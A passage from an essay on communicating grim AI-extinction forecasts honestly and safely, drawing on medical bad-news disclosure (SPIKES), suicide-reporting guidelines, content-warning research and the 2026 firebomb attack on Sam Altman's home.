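The comparison with AI has limits. People in L'Aquila could protect themselves by leaving their houses, but individuals have no equivalent protection from superintelligence. False reassurance about AI would do harm more slowly, by weakening support for laws and research. The L'Aquila scientists' position is more like that of AI researchers, who may one day hear a minister or chief executive assure the public that experts see no danger. The law may not require researchers to correct this, but they have good reason to object publicly when an official uses their authority to reassure people falsely.

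### The AI Doc

Some filmmakers have tried to offer hope about AI without hiding the danger. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached American cinemas in March 2026, follows its co-director Daniel Roher as he prepares to become a father and asks what sort of world his child will live in. He begins each interview by asking what AI is (DiCristino, 2026). The interviewees include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

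Roher made the film with Charlie Tyrell. The Fort Lauderdale film festival's synopsis, FLIFF's *The AI Doc*, calls it an "inspiring call to attention" and adds that "the future is not automatic", which makes the same point as "what we do matters". In Toronto Life's *Model Citizen* (2026), Roher explained that an apocaloptimist refuses to choose between believing that AI will end the world and believing that it will save it. He said this "isn't naïve" and called it a discipline of feeling awe and anxiety at once.

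By the philosophers' definitions, this sounds more like hope than optimism, because Roher doesn't claim that a good outcome is likely. People who know only the title could still think he looked into the danger and concluded that everything would probably be all right.

Critics disagreed about how much the film teaches. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave it four stars out of five and called it "delightful, if cloying". The reviewer observed that the interviewees predict both doom and salvation, and all seem convinced they are right. Reviewers for Engadget (*The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*) and FilmSpeak (*The AI Doc*) thought it offered little new or didn't go deep enough.

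Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, calls the film brilliant in his *Movie Review*. He describes how Roher becomes frightened, grows more frightened after talking to people who expect disaster, and then looks for reasons to be optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks the optimists Roher finds leave him "somewhat fooled".

A story that moves from fear to hope can persuade viewers that the evidence became more hopeful too. Roher may feel better because he learned something about AI, because he has a new baby, or because he spent a week with cheerful people. To his credit, he lets viewers watch him look for comfort, so they can judge whether he found good reasons for it. A film that presented only his final mood would be much more likely to mislead them. Reviews can't show what audiences took from Roher's film. To find out, someone would have to ask viewers, before and after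 watching, how likely they think a disaster is and what they intend to do.

### Whether to act more optimistic than you are

A leader might accept everything so far and still think some pretence is justified, because morale can change the odds. McKinnon uses the example of a person who has to jump a crevasse and doesn't know whether she can. She is more likely to make it if she believes she can. La Vie des idées' *Climate Hope*, discussing the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, points out that despair can help to bring about what people fear. McKinnon put it more strongly in an interview on The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*: "if the young lose hope, we are all lost".

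Suppose, for example, that a campaign for an AI treaty has a 10% chance of success if its supporters stay at home and a 60% chance with a large turnout. They will turn out only if they think success is more likely than not. The organiser can truthfully tell them, "If we all turn out, we'll probably win."

The case is harder if a large turnout would raise the chance of winning only to 30%. Supporters who know this will stay at home, and the campaign's chance will stay at 10%. If the organiser tells them they will probably win, they will turn out and the chance will rise to 30%. When everyone's life may depend on the result, many people would think she was wrong to insist on telling the truth.

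But she will need her supporters again. Suppose they discover the lie, and in the next campaign turnout really would raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%. If they no longer believe her, she loses 50 percentage points, more than the 20 she gained from the lie. Bok argues that liars overlook harms like this because they weigh each lie on its own. They also overestimate their chances of escaping detection and forget that their lies damage trust in their profession and in other people generally. Bok wrote in *Lying* that when trust "shatters or wears away, institutions collapse" (quoted in WWURA's *Lying*).

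Bok's lecture uses the 1918 influenza epidemic in the United States as an example. The government wanted to keep morale high for the First World War and had made it a crime to speak out against the war. Newspapers stayed upbeat and told readers not to worry if they took precautions such as washing their hands. As the deaths mounted, people stopped believing official statements and had nowhere else to turn for guidance. Bok thinks thousands of lives might have been saved if critics had been free to challenge the government. Wartime censorship did much of this damage, so we can't tell from this case how much harm a few optimistic speeches would do.

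AI leaders would probably struggle to keep up a pretence, since Coxon has already told the public that they sound calmer in the press than in private. They also have little public trust to lose, as the Quinnipiac poll found.

The crevasse example also assumes the woman is already committed to going forward. For someone who could still turn back, confidence makes a fatal jump more likely. If AI companies and governments feel sure that alignment will work out, they may build superintelligence sooner, whereas doubt might have made them stop.

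A leader can still stay composed and work hard for an unlikely success. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes hope as acting as if a good outcome were likely, even if you don't believe it. Martin replies that hopeful people usually look at the real odds and decide they are good enough to try, rather than pretending they are better. An organiser could tell her supporters, "I think we have about a 30% chance if you come, and 10% if you don't. I've never worked on anything more important, so I'll be there." Fewer people may turn up than if she had promised victory, but they will have reason to believe her next time.

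## Lessons from how doctors break bad news

Like people who share grim AI forecasts, doctors have had to choose between honesty and comfort. For most of American history they kept bad news from patients and considered this normal, according to *The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* by Sisk, Frankel and colleagues. They changed their minds in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have since studied how to tell people that they may die.

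### From silence to disclosure

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago. Of 219 doctors, 90% said they generally did not tell patients that they had cancer, according to a Saudi article, *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*. Some would speak of a "growth" or a "lesion" instead. They thought this was kind. According to CancerNetwork, a site for oncologists, doctors then did not distinguish between what was good for a patient and what was good medically. But in surveys between 1948 and 1962, 60% to 64% of Americans said that a person with cancer should be told.

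Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, gave Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. This time, 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell the patient. The surveys were done at different hospitals and most of the second group didn't reply, so the figures may exaggerate the change, but not by enough to account for all of it.

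Cancer treatment had improved, so a doctor who named the disease could also offer treatment. Silence had also failed to protect many patients. *Awareness of Dying* (1965), by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, drew on their observations of dying patients and hospital staff in California. It described how patients often worked out that they were dying, then joined the staff in pretending otherwise. A patient in that position is just as frightened as one who has been told, and has nobody to talk to.

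Patients also need the truth to make their own decisions, such as whether to have more chemotherapy or when to write a will. A patient who catches a doctor lying about a tumour has little reason to believe that doctor's later report of a clear scan. In a 1982 survey of 1,251 Americans, 96% said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85% would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave.

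Novack and colleagues did not think research had changed the doctors' minds. Both generations said clinical experience had done most to shape their policies, yet those policies were opposite. We should be just as wary of a journalist or an executive who says experience shows that the public can or can't cope with a grim AI forecast.

### The exception for harmful truths

Doctors kept one exception, therapeutic privilege, which lets them withhold information if hearing it would seriously harm the patient. A clear case is a patient who would probably attempt suicide if told of a risk. *The conundrums of the reasonable patient standard in English medical law* gives a harder example, based on an Australian case. A severely depressed man needs a drug that may damage his eyes, and his doctor fears that the shock of hearing this could blind him immediately.

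Without strict limits, the exception would cover almost any bad news. In 1959 Jerry Canterbury had back surgery, fell in hospital two days later and was paralysed. *Clinical Informed Consent and ABA* reports that his surgeon, William Spence, had not mentioned the risk of paralysis because he didn't want to deter him from the operation. Ruling on his case in 1972, a US federal appeals court accepted that therapeutic privilege exists but warned that without tight limits it "might devour the disclosure rule itself". The court said a doctor could not use it merely because a patient might refuse treatment.

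The United Kingdom's Supreme Court took a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), allowing doctors to withhold information only if disclosing it would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health. The court did not define serious detriment, and *Ten years on*, a 2026 review, still lists the limits of the exception as unresolved. *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, a commentary on English and Singaporean law, quotes the finding that few cases mention the exception and none has accepted it as a defence.

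The American Medical Association's code of ethics calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent. In an emergency, the code's *2.1.1 Informed Consent* (2022) lets doctors treat a patient who can't take part in the decision, but they must explain at the earliest opportunity. *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* points out that a clinician can judge somebody's medical interests without knowing much about the rest of their life.

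An AI executive who plays down the risk of extinction because the public might reject the technology has the same reason for silence as Spence, and the court rejected that reason. An official who fears a panic has a better reason, but the privilege doesn't cover that either. The privilege applies when a doctor knows a particular patient and expects the news to seriously harm them, and an official knows almost none of the people listening.

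*Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent*, a 2026 proposal for Chinese law, would let doctors withhold some information but never hide a diagnosis from a patient who asks. That would be a good rule for AI researchers too. They needn't bring up their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at a wedding, but if another guest sincerely asks whether they are worried, they shouldn't say no if they are.

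### The SPIKES protocol

Once doctors had agreed to tell patients the truth, they needed to learn how. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) offered cancer doctors a six-step protocol named after the initials of its steps.

| Step | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private place, sits down, lets the patient choose who else is there, and says how much time they have |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands, for example "What have you been told about your medical situation so far?" |
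| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know, and offers to answer questions later or speak to a relative |
| Knowledge | Warns that bad news is coming, then gives it in small pieces and plain words, checking that the patient follows |
| Emotions | Pauses, works out what the patient feels and why, and acknowledges it, for example "I wish the news were better" |
| Strategy and summary | Asks whether the patient is ready to talk about what comes next, then agrees a plan |

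In the second and third steps, the doctor asks before telling because, as Baile and colleagues point out, the impact of bad news depends on what the person expected. A woman who thinks she has strained a muscle will be shocked to hear that her breast cancer has returned, whereas someone who has suspected it for weeks may be less surprised. Baile and colleagues also warn doctors against excessive bluntness and against saying "There is nothing more we can do for you", since even a patient who can't be cured usually wants help with pain and other symptoms.

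Baile and colleagues admitted that they hadn't derived the whole protocol from data. Their evidence was mainly that doctors felt more confident after a workshop. Other studies have the same weakness of relying on doctors' own ratings of their ability. In *Breaking Bad News*, obstetricians handling high-risk pregnancies felt better able to give bad news after SPIKES training, but 90 completed the questionnaire beforehand and only 40 afterwards.

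Training changes what doctors say. Anthony Back and colleagues (2007) recorded 115 trainee cancer specialists talking to actors before and after a course called Oncotalk. The share of trainees who used the word "cancer" when giving the diagnosis rose from 16% to 54%. *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) describes Oncotalk as building on the SPIKES protocol.

The benefit to patients is much less clear. In a trial that J. Randall Curtis and colleagues published in 2013, 472 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners received either a similar course or their usual education. Patients and families did not rate the trained group's communication any higher, and the trained group's patients reported slightly more symptoms of depression. Perhaps the trainees spoke more openly about death without yet being good at it, but the trial can't show this. An AI researcher who has only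 read the six steps in a table should not assume that using them will make listeners feel better.

Sisk and Mack (2018), in *How Should We Enhance the Process and Purpose of Prognostic Communication*, offer another reason for modest results. Most of the few existing programmes teach doctors how to discuss a prognosis but do little to make them more willing to do it. A doctor who would rather avoid the subject can follow every step and still leave the patient uninformed.

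### Whether a frank prognosis destroys hope

At a 1998 cancer conference, Baile and colleagues asked doctors what they found hardest about giving bad news. An average of 58% over two days chose being honest without taking away hope. Psychologists have found that people dislike delivering bad news, especially to someone who already seems upset.

Many doctors soften bad news. For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, Elizabeth Lamont and Nicholas Christakis asked the doctors of 326 patients entering five Chicago hospices for an honest estimate of each patient's survival, and what they would say if the patient insisted on knowing. The doctors would give their real estimate only 37% of the time, no estimate 23% of the time, and a different estimate, usually a more hopeful one, 40% of the time. Later, Daugherty and Hlubocky surveyed 729 American cancer doctors.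 Of these, 98% said they usually told terminally ill patients that they would die, but only 43% said they always or usually told them when it was likely to happen.

The evidence suggests that frankness does less damage than these doctors fear. Andrea Enzinger and colleagues (2015) followed 590 people with advanced cancer, half of whom died within about five and a half months. Although 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, only 18% recalled a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to guess how long they had, those who remembered being told typically said 12 months, while the others typically said 48. The informed patients were not sadder or more anxious, and their relationship with the doctor was no worse.

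Jennifer Mack and colleagues (2007) studied 194 parents of children with cancer. Those who recalled hearing more about the prognosis were more likely to say that the doctor's communication made them feel hopeful, even when a cure was unlikely. Thomas Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 27 people with advanced cancer written information about their prospects, including that they could not be cured. Their scores on a hope questionnaire hardly changed afterward.

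None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear the truth or not. Doctors may be franker with patients who seem strong, and patients who ask may cope better than those who don't. Twenty-seven people are also too few to rule out harm to a small minority. It's fair to conclude that a frank prognosis doesn't usually destroy hope, at least when it comes from a doctor who keeps caring for the patient.

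Patients may also hope for things other than a cure, such as less pain or living until a daughter's wedding, and Baile and colleagues tell doctors to discuss goals that are still possible. People frightened by AI can likewise hope for good years with their families. Their outlook is also better than these patients', since most AI researchers who give an estimate think humanity will probably survive.

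### Cultures and families

People differ in how much they want to know and who they want to hear it from. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Among European Americans, 87% thought doctors should tell a patient about a cancer that had spread, as did 88% of African Americans. The figure was 65% for Mexican Americans and 47% for Korean Americans, who more often wanted the family to handle such matters.

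Nearly half of the Korean Americans wanted disclosure, so asking patients what they want is more reliable than guessing from the group they belong to. Families can also misjudge what patients want. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004), in *Breaking bad news*, observe that many Chinese families object to telling the patient, although most people in a Hong Kong population study wanted the information. Doctors may underestimate how much patients want to know. In *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 94% of patients wanted to know any prognosis, but 21% of doctors believed that their patients wanted to hear only about curable conditions.

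People can want the truth without wanting to control who gives it. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004), in *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, received 246 replies to a postal survey in Tokyo. Among people who wanted to know their full diagnosis without delay, 70% would accept the doctor's discretion and 66% the family's decision. Someone may likewise prefer to let a husband or sister follow the news about AI and pass on whatever matters. That is reasonable if they chose the arrangement, but not if a husband secretly hides the newspaper from them.

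### "Are we going to die?"

A woman at a friend's birthday party might ask an AI researcher how dangerous AI is. If he thinks there's about a 10% chance that it will kill everyone by 2050, following SPIKES, a protocol doctors use to break bad news, would mean slowing down before he gives her that figure.

**Setting.** He shouldn't answer over the music with a glass in his hand. He could say, "I'd like to answer that properly. Shall we sit outside? I've got half an hour before my train."

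**Perception.** He asks, "What have you heard? Did something happen today that made you ask?" She says she read that scientists expect everyone to be dead by 2030. If he had started with his own estimate, he might not have learned that she believed something much worse.

**Invitation.** He says, "I can tell you what I think the chances are, or we can just talk about what's worrying you. You don't have to hear numbers tonight." If she says no to the numbers, he should leave them out. Suppose she says she wants to know.

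**Knowledge.** "Some of this is frightening. I don't think we're likely to all be dead by 2030, and most researchers don't either. But I do think there's a real danger of it happening by 2050, about one in ten. That's my own guess. Plenty of people who know as much as I do would say one in a hundred or less, and some would say one in two." Then he stops and asks, "Is that better or worse than you expected?" He doesn't describe how an AI might do it unless she asks.

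**Emotions.** If she cries, he waits, then says, "I'm sorry. It's a horrible thing to think about, and I've had bad nights over it too." He doesn't try to reassure her with more statistics. If she gets angry and asks why he still works on it, he answers the question instead of commenting on her feelings.

**Strategy and summary.** He can say, "So I think we'll probably be all right, but the risk is much too high, and people can still bring it down. Do you want to talk about that, or have you had enough for tonight?" If she wants to help, he can name an organisation that is pressing for safety laws. He can also ask who she's going home to, and say, "Ring me on Sunday if you're still worrying about it."

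A researcher who believed disaster was 90% likely could follow the same steps, but at the fourth step he would have to say that he thinks disaster will probably happen and that many other experts strongly disagree.

### Where the comparison fails

A researcher talking to one person can ask how much she wants to know, but a broadcaster can't ask two million viewers. The closest substitute is to warn people what is coming and put the details where they have to choose to read them. This fails when the forecast is in the headline. *An "ethics of strangers"?* describes doctors who withhold the truth from patients they don't know as making an educated guess about what will help. A broadcaster also has to guess, and any choice will be wrong for some viewers.

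McCollom and Tsang note that electronic records now sometimes show patients a test result before they have spoken to their oncologist, which is closer to coming across a post on X. They suggest that doctors ask patients beforehand how they want to receive results, and encourage anxious patients to choose someone else to look first. Nobody can do this for every reader of Evan Hubinger's posts, but friends can ask one another how they want to hear such news and offer to read a post first for someone who is anxious.

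Telling people about grim AI forecasts is more like telling patients they are at risk of psychosis than telling them they have cancer. A cancer diagnosis usually rests on a tissue sample, and a second pathologist will usually agree with the first, whereas two AI experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Doctors give the diagnosis of psychosis risk to people with mild or early symptoms, most of whom don't develop psychosis in the next few years. In a framework for disclosing that diagnosis, the psychiatrist Cheryl Corcoran worries that those who would never have become ill may be left feeling "fragile, damaged or a little bit sick", and may lose motivation for a future that seems under threat. Hearing that there is a 10% chance of extinction could have the same effect on people who, by that estimate, would probably have lived on. This is a strong reason to state the uncertainty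 at the same time as the risk.

An oncologist will also see the patient again and can correct a misunderstanding then, but most people who publish a forecast never find out how readers understood it. They can at least answer questions for a few days after publishing and correct newspapers that misreport the forecast.

The largest difference between a medical prognosis and an AI forecast is treatment. A patient can start chemotherapy without anyone else's agreement, but one person can't make superintelligence safe. The need to act together also complicates the right not to know. A patient who avoids her prognosis mostly affects herself and her family, whereas if everybody avoided the subject of AI, nobody would press for laws. Still, a society needs only enough informed citizens to make good decisions, so not every frightened person has to study the odds.

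Finally, doctors don't give their patients cancer, whereas some of the people warning about AI are building it.

### Hospice for a civilisation

Some people have taken the medical comparison much further. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat from September 2021, Yudkowsky dismissed one researcher's hope of proving mathematically that AI systems were safe. A forum commenter, who said they didn't know whether they believed Yudkowsky, then asked what people should do if he was right that humanity was doomed barring a miracle.

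The commenter proposed a civilisational hospice. People with several terminal illnesses often stop seeking a cure and receive care that keeps them comfortable. The commenter thought people could similarly stop trying to prevent extinction and help those alive now, for example by preventing deaths from malaria. The commenter also suggested, partly in jest, that people might encourage other catastrophes so that humanity would die before AI could do something worse.

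This reasoning assumes a settled prognosis. Doctors who refer people to a hospice have seen how the same disease progressed in thousands of others, yet Christakis and Lamont found in 2000 that doctors referring patients to Chicago hospices overestimated their survival about fivefold on average. Those doctors were too hopeful, so their mistakes don't suggest that AI pessimists are too gloomy. But if forecasts are that unreliable for a familiar disease, nobody should treat a forecast about an unprecedented event as certain.

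The commenter wrote that the numbers for work on existential risk had turned out to be "all zero". Yudkowsky, however, thought the chance of survival was tiny but could still be raised. Even if the commenter was right, delaying a dangerous AI by a year would be worth a lot, and hospice would make sense only once delay had become hopeless. Nobody has the authority to decide when that point has come. A dying patient chooses hospice for herself and can leave if she improves, but people who gave up on preventing extinction would be choosing for everyone else.

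The malaria charity is a good idea whether or not the forecast is right. Encouraging other catastrophes would be monstrous either way, and if the forecast were wrong, doing so could kill people who would otherwise have lived. Even a hospice, whose patients are expected to die, doesn't hasten their deaths. The commenter's last suggestion was to avoid despair, since many people in the past have believed the end was coming and still enjoyed their lives. People can take that advice without agreeing that nothing can be done.

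## Protecting vulnerable people in the audience

People who publish a grim forecast can't check whether each reader is depressed, as a doctor can before giving a patient bad news, and some readers may already be thinking about suicide. Journalists have long had the same problem when they report suicides, so researchers and health organisations have written rules, known as safe messaging, to help them avoid harming vulnerable readers.

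Anyone who is thinking about suicide can talk to somebody now. People in the United States and Canada can call or text 988 at any hour, and people in the UK and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries.

### How news coverage affects suicide

The hero of Goethe's late eighteenth-century novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* dies by suicide. Several European countries banned the book after readers appeared to imitate him, and researchers now use the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after media coverage of a suicide.

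In 1974, David Phillips used 20 years of American records to test whether news stories about suicide lead to more suicides. Front-page stories about a suicide had appeared in 33 months, and in 26 of them significantly more people than usual died by suicide. Researchers have since published more than 100 studies of the question, according to *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's current guide for journalists.

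*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports, over periods of two months or less. After coverage of a celebrity's suicide, the rate rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When reports described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

Because these studies are not experiments, other events in the same weeks might affect the suicide rate. But the rise usually peaks within three days and fades within about two weeks. After one celebrity's death in Austria, the rise was larger in regions where more people received the country's biggest newspaper. Suicides also don't fall below normal afterwards, as they would if the coverage had only hastened deaths that were about to happen anyway.

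A modest percentage rise in suicides can mean many deaths. After a famous actor died in 2014, suicides in the United States rose by about 10%, or 1,841 additional deaths in five months. *Patterns of suicide mortality* reports that researchers studying England and Wales cite similar rises in Canada and Australia, despite successful work with journalists there to improve coverage.

Coverage can also help when it shows someone overcoming a suicidal crisis. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is close to suicide until others remind him of alternatives. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled trials that randomly assigned people to such a story or to unrelated material. Among 633 vulnerable people in six trials, those who received the hopeful story had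 slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards (d = −0.22, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.04). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group had fewer such thoughts than about 59% of the comparison group.

The trials followed people for at most four weeks and found no clear effect on their willingness to seek help. They were far too small to measure deaths. Better evidence on deaths comes from a study of a song by the American rapper Logic about calling a crisis line. During the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line took 6.9% more calls than expected, and 245 fewer people died by suicide than expected, a fall of 5.5%. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed.

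It is harder to show that giving journalists guidelines on reporting suicide saves lives. After Austrian journalists received guidelines in 1987, sensational coverage of one kind of suicide in Vienna declined and those deaths fell by 75%. But Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found only three studies that measured deaths, too few for a firm conclusion. Across 15 studies from 11 countries, reports became about a third more likely to leave out the method. The researchers think guidelines are unlikely to do harm and may well help.

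### What this means for an AI forecast

The 13% figure doesn't apply to grim AI forecasts. A celebrity's suicide gives vulnerable people an act to imitate, by somebody they may identify with, whereas an extinction forecast describes deaths that nobody chooses. If a forecast harms a vulnerable reader, it probably does so by adding to their hopelessness or taking away a reason to plan for the future, effects that the suicide studies didn't measure.

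Even a very rare reaction would matter with a large enough audience. X counted about 171 million views of Jacob Coxon's thread. Suppose that one view in 100,000 tipped somebody into a crisis:

171,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1,710

The rate is invented, and one person can account for several views. If each reader saw the thread three times on average, it reached 57 million people, and a rate of one crisis per 100,000 readers would mean 570 crises. At one per ten million, there would be about six. Nobody knows the true rate, and it could be zero.

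Nobody could find it by looking for readers who came to harm, either. More than 700,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide. If Coxon's 57 million imagined readers were typical of the world's population, nearly 100 would die by suicide in an average week, whether or not they had seen the thread. A reporter could find one of these deaths and wrongly blame Coxon.

Suicide always has several causes, and the World Health Organization tells journalists not to reduce it to one. The Il Foglio column *No sooner have you prepared for one apocalypse than another one arrives* (2026) breaks this rule by moving from forecasts of climate disaster and AI "genocide" to suicidal feelings among thirteen-year-olds, without evidence that the forecasts lead to the feelings. A frightened parent who reads this may start to see every mention of AI as a danger to their child.

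### Adapting the rules

The guide for journalists lists six things to do and eight to avoid. The second column below adapts its advice to AI forecasts. This adaptation is not official advice, and the research on suicide reporting can't show whether it works.

| Rule for reporting suicide | Adapted to an AI forecast |
|---|---|
| Say where to find help | Keep, and also say what people can do about AI |
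| Give accurate facts | Keep, including how far experts disagree |
| Tell stories of coping | Keep, without implying that the danger has passed |
| Take extra care with celebrities | Keep when a famous person expresses despair |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people | Keep for frightened people, and let them check their quotes |
| Recognise that journalists may be affected | Keep |
| Don't make it the top story or repeat it unduly | Drop for important new warnings, but don't repeat old ones as news |
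| Don't describe the method | Explain the argument, but leave out gruesome scenes and dangerous technical details |
| Don't name the place | Drop, except for the homes of people involved |
| Don't romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Keep |
| Don't give a single cause | Keep for any suicide or violence linked to a forecast |
| Don't sensationalise headlines | Keep, but don't avoid the word "extinction" |
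| Don't use pictures or recordings of the scene | Avoid pictures of killer robots and mass death |
| Don't report the details of a suicide note | Keep, and extend it to an attacker's manifesto |

Media reports that repeat the myth that suicide is inevitable are more likely to lead to imitation. A forecaster who presents extinction as inevitable may encourage a similar fatalism. Someone whose p(doom) is 95% shouldn't pretend it is lower, but can say that it's a personal estimate and that most researchers give a much lower one. A depressed listener may still hear "probably" as "certainly", so it's worth saying outright that the outcome isn't settled.

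**Death as a solution.** Nobody should suggest, even as a joke, that dying early is a sensible response to a grim forecast, or praise people who sacrifice themselves to stop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan "Death With Dignity" breaks this rule. He meant it as a call to keep working, but a reader in crisis may see only the slogan.

If someone tells a friend that AI has left them with no reason to live, the friend is right to ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide. Talking openly can give the person time to reconsider, although people often fear that asking will put the idea in their head. Suicidal crises are often short, and many people who survive a near-fatal attempt are later glad they did. The friend can stay with the person and help them reach a crisis line or a doctor without first changing their mind about AI.

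**Headlines.** An Indian Express headline, "AI can kill humanity in a decade", makes a disputed forecast sound like an established capability. "AI researcher puts risk of human extinction above 10% within ten years" is still frightening, but readers can see it is one person's estimate. The guide advises leaving the word "suicide" out of headlines, but leaving out "extinction" here would mislead people about what the researcher said.

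The stories that helped in the trials were about people who had suicidal thoughts and got through them. A similar story about worry over AI might describe a software engineer who stopped sleeping after reading the September warnings, told her sister, limited how often she read about AI, and now spends one evening a month writing to legislators. She may still think the risk is 10%. The story would mislead readers if she recovered by deciding the danger was imaginary, unless she had good evidence for that.

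The guide also warns against making such people look heroic or miraculous, because readers in crisis may feel they could never do the same. Stories about several ordinary people who coped in different ways are therefore more useful than one about a prominent researcher who responded to her fear by founding an institute.

Contact details for crisis services work best at the beginning of an article, and one or two services are better than a long list. But ending a warning about AI with only a crisis line implies that anyone who takes the forecast seriously is ill. Most worried readers need something they can do about the danger, and a few need to speak to someone right away. An article can offer both in two sentences. On X, the details should go in the post most likely to spread, since many people will never see the rest of the thread.

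### Where the rules don't fit

A newspaper can leave the method out of a suicide report, put the story on an inside page, or not run it, because readers rarely need to know exactly how a stranger died. An AI warning is meant to tell people something they need to know, and they are less able to judge it without the probability, the timeframe or the reasons. If editors put every AI forecast on an inside page, they would protect some vulnerable readers but leave everyone else unaware of a risk to their lives.

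Repetition is harder to judge. People who want a law passed have to repeat their message, because politicians forget and voters are busy. But in suicide coverage, repeated stories are among those most strongly linked to imitation, and according to the guide, even flooding a community with prevention stories can do harm. Editors could cover AI risk when there is a new experiment, law or incident, and skip repeated stories about executives saying they are scared.

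Campaigners have less reason to hold back, but they have more control over what they commission. The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections* excerpts an article about AI safety groups trying to recruit content creators to warn the public. A group that pays for a video can require the creator to tell viewers where to find help and to leave out invented scenes of people dying. It should also ask how old the creator's followers are.

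### Content warnings

A content warning is a notice that distressing material follows, such as "This article discusses human extinction." In a 2023 meta-analysis of 12 studies, Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet found that warnings did not make people less upset by the material, and made them more anxious while they waited for it. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

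Warnings don't seem to work better for trauma survivors. Jones, Bellet and McNally randomly assigned 451 survivors to read disturbing passages from literature with or without a warning. The warnings didn't help, even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma, and they seemed to make survivors see their trauma as more central to their identity.

These studies mostly used passages, pictures or films, not forecasts that threaten the reader personally. A warning could still help the occasional person who knows that tonight is a bad time to read about extinction, even if the average result barely showed it. But the warning has to give that person a real choice, so a notice below a headline saying that everyone may die by 2036 comes too late. "This article discusses whether AI could cause human extinction, and the third section describes how" lets readers skip that section, while "Some readers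 may find this disturbing" mostly prompts them to be afraid. Editors still need to word the article carefully, whichever notice they use.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A frightened person may also harm somebody else. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting fire to an exterior gate but injuring nobody. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities allege that the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas there.

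San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and federal prosecutors brought further charges. A federal complaint alleges that he travelled to California to kill Altman and carried a document that referred to humanity's extinction by AI and appeared to list other AI executives. He has not been convicted. At a court appearance on 8 July, new details about his mental health emerged and a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

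If the document is his, it is strong evidence that he feared extinction from AI, but weaker evidence of why he acted when others with the same fear did not. Prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if they could prove he meant to influence policy or intimidate officials, according to 444's *Molotov-koktéllal támadt az OpenAI vezetőjének otthonára egy texasi férfi* (2026), a Hungarian account of a Reuters report. In June, police were still investigating whether he had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

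Two days after the attack, somebody fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people and later released them, and no one has confirmed a connection. The evidence does not support citing the two incidents as a wave of anti-AI violence.

Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, blamed the public discussion. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of it was "not necessarily responsible" and that expressing such ideas publicly had consequences. He contrasted people who think AI will bring abundance with "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity.

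Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replies that AI executives were doomers themselves when it suited them. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. His response to the attack was more careful than Lehane's. According to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026), Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but urged restraint in how people express it.

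Lehane is right that words can have consequences, and research on suicide reporting supports him on that point. But a warning can be true even if one listener responds with violence, and a company building the technology benefits from quieter critics. Belief in the danger is also a poor predictor of violence. The 20% of adults who told YouGov that AI was very likely to destroy humanity represent more than 50 million Americans, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Fear may still have contributed in this case, since even an extremely rare reaction can happen once in an audience that large.

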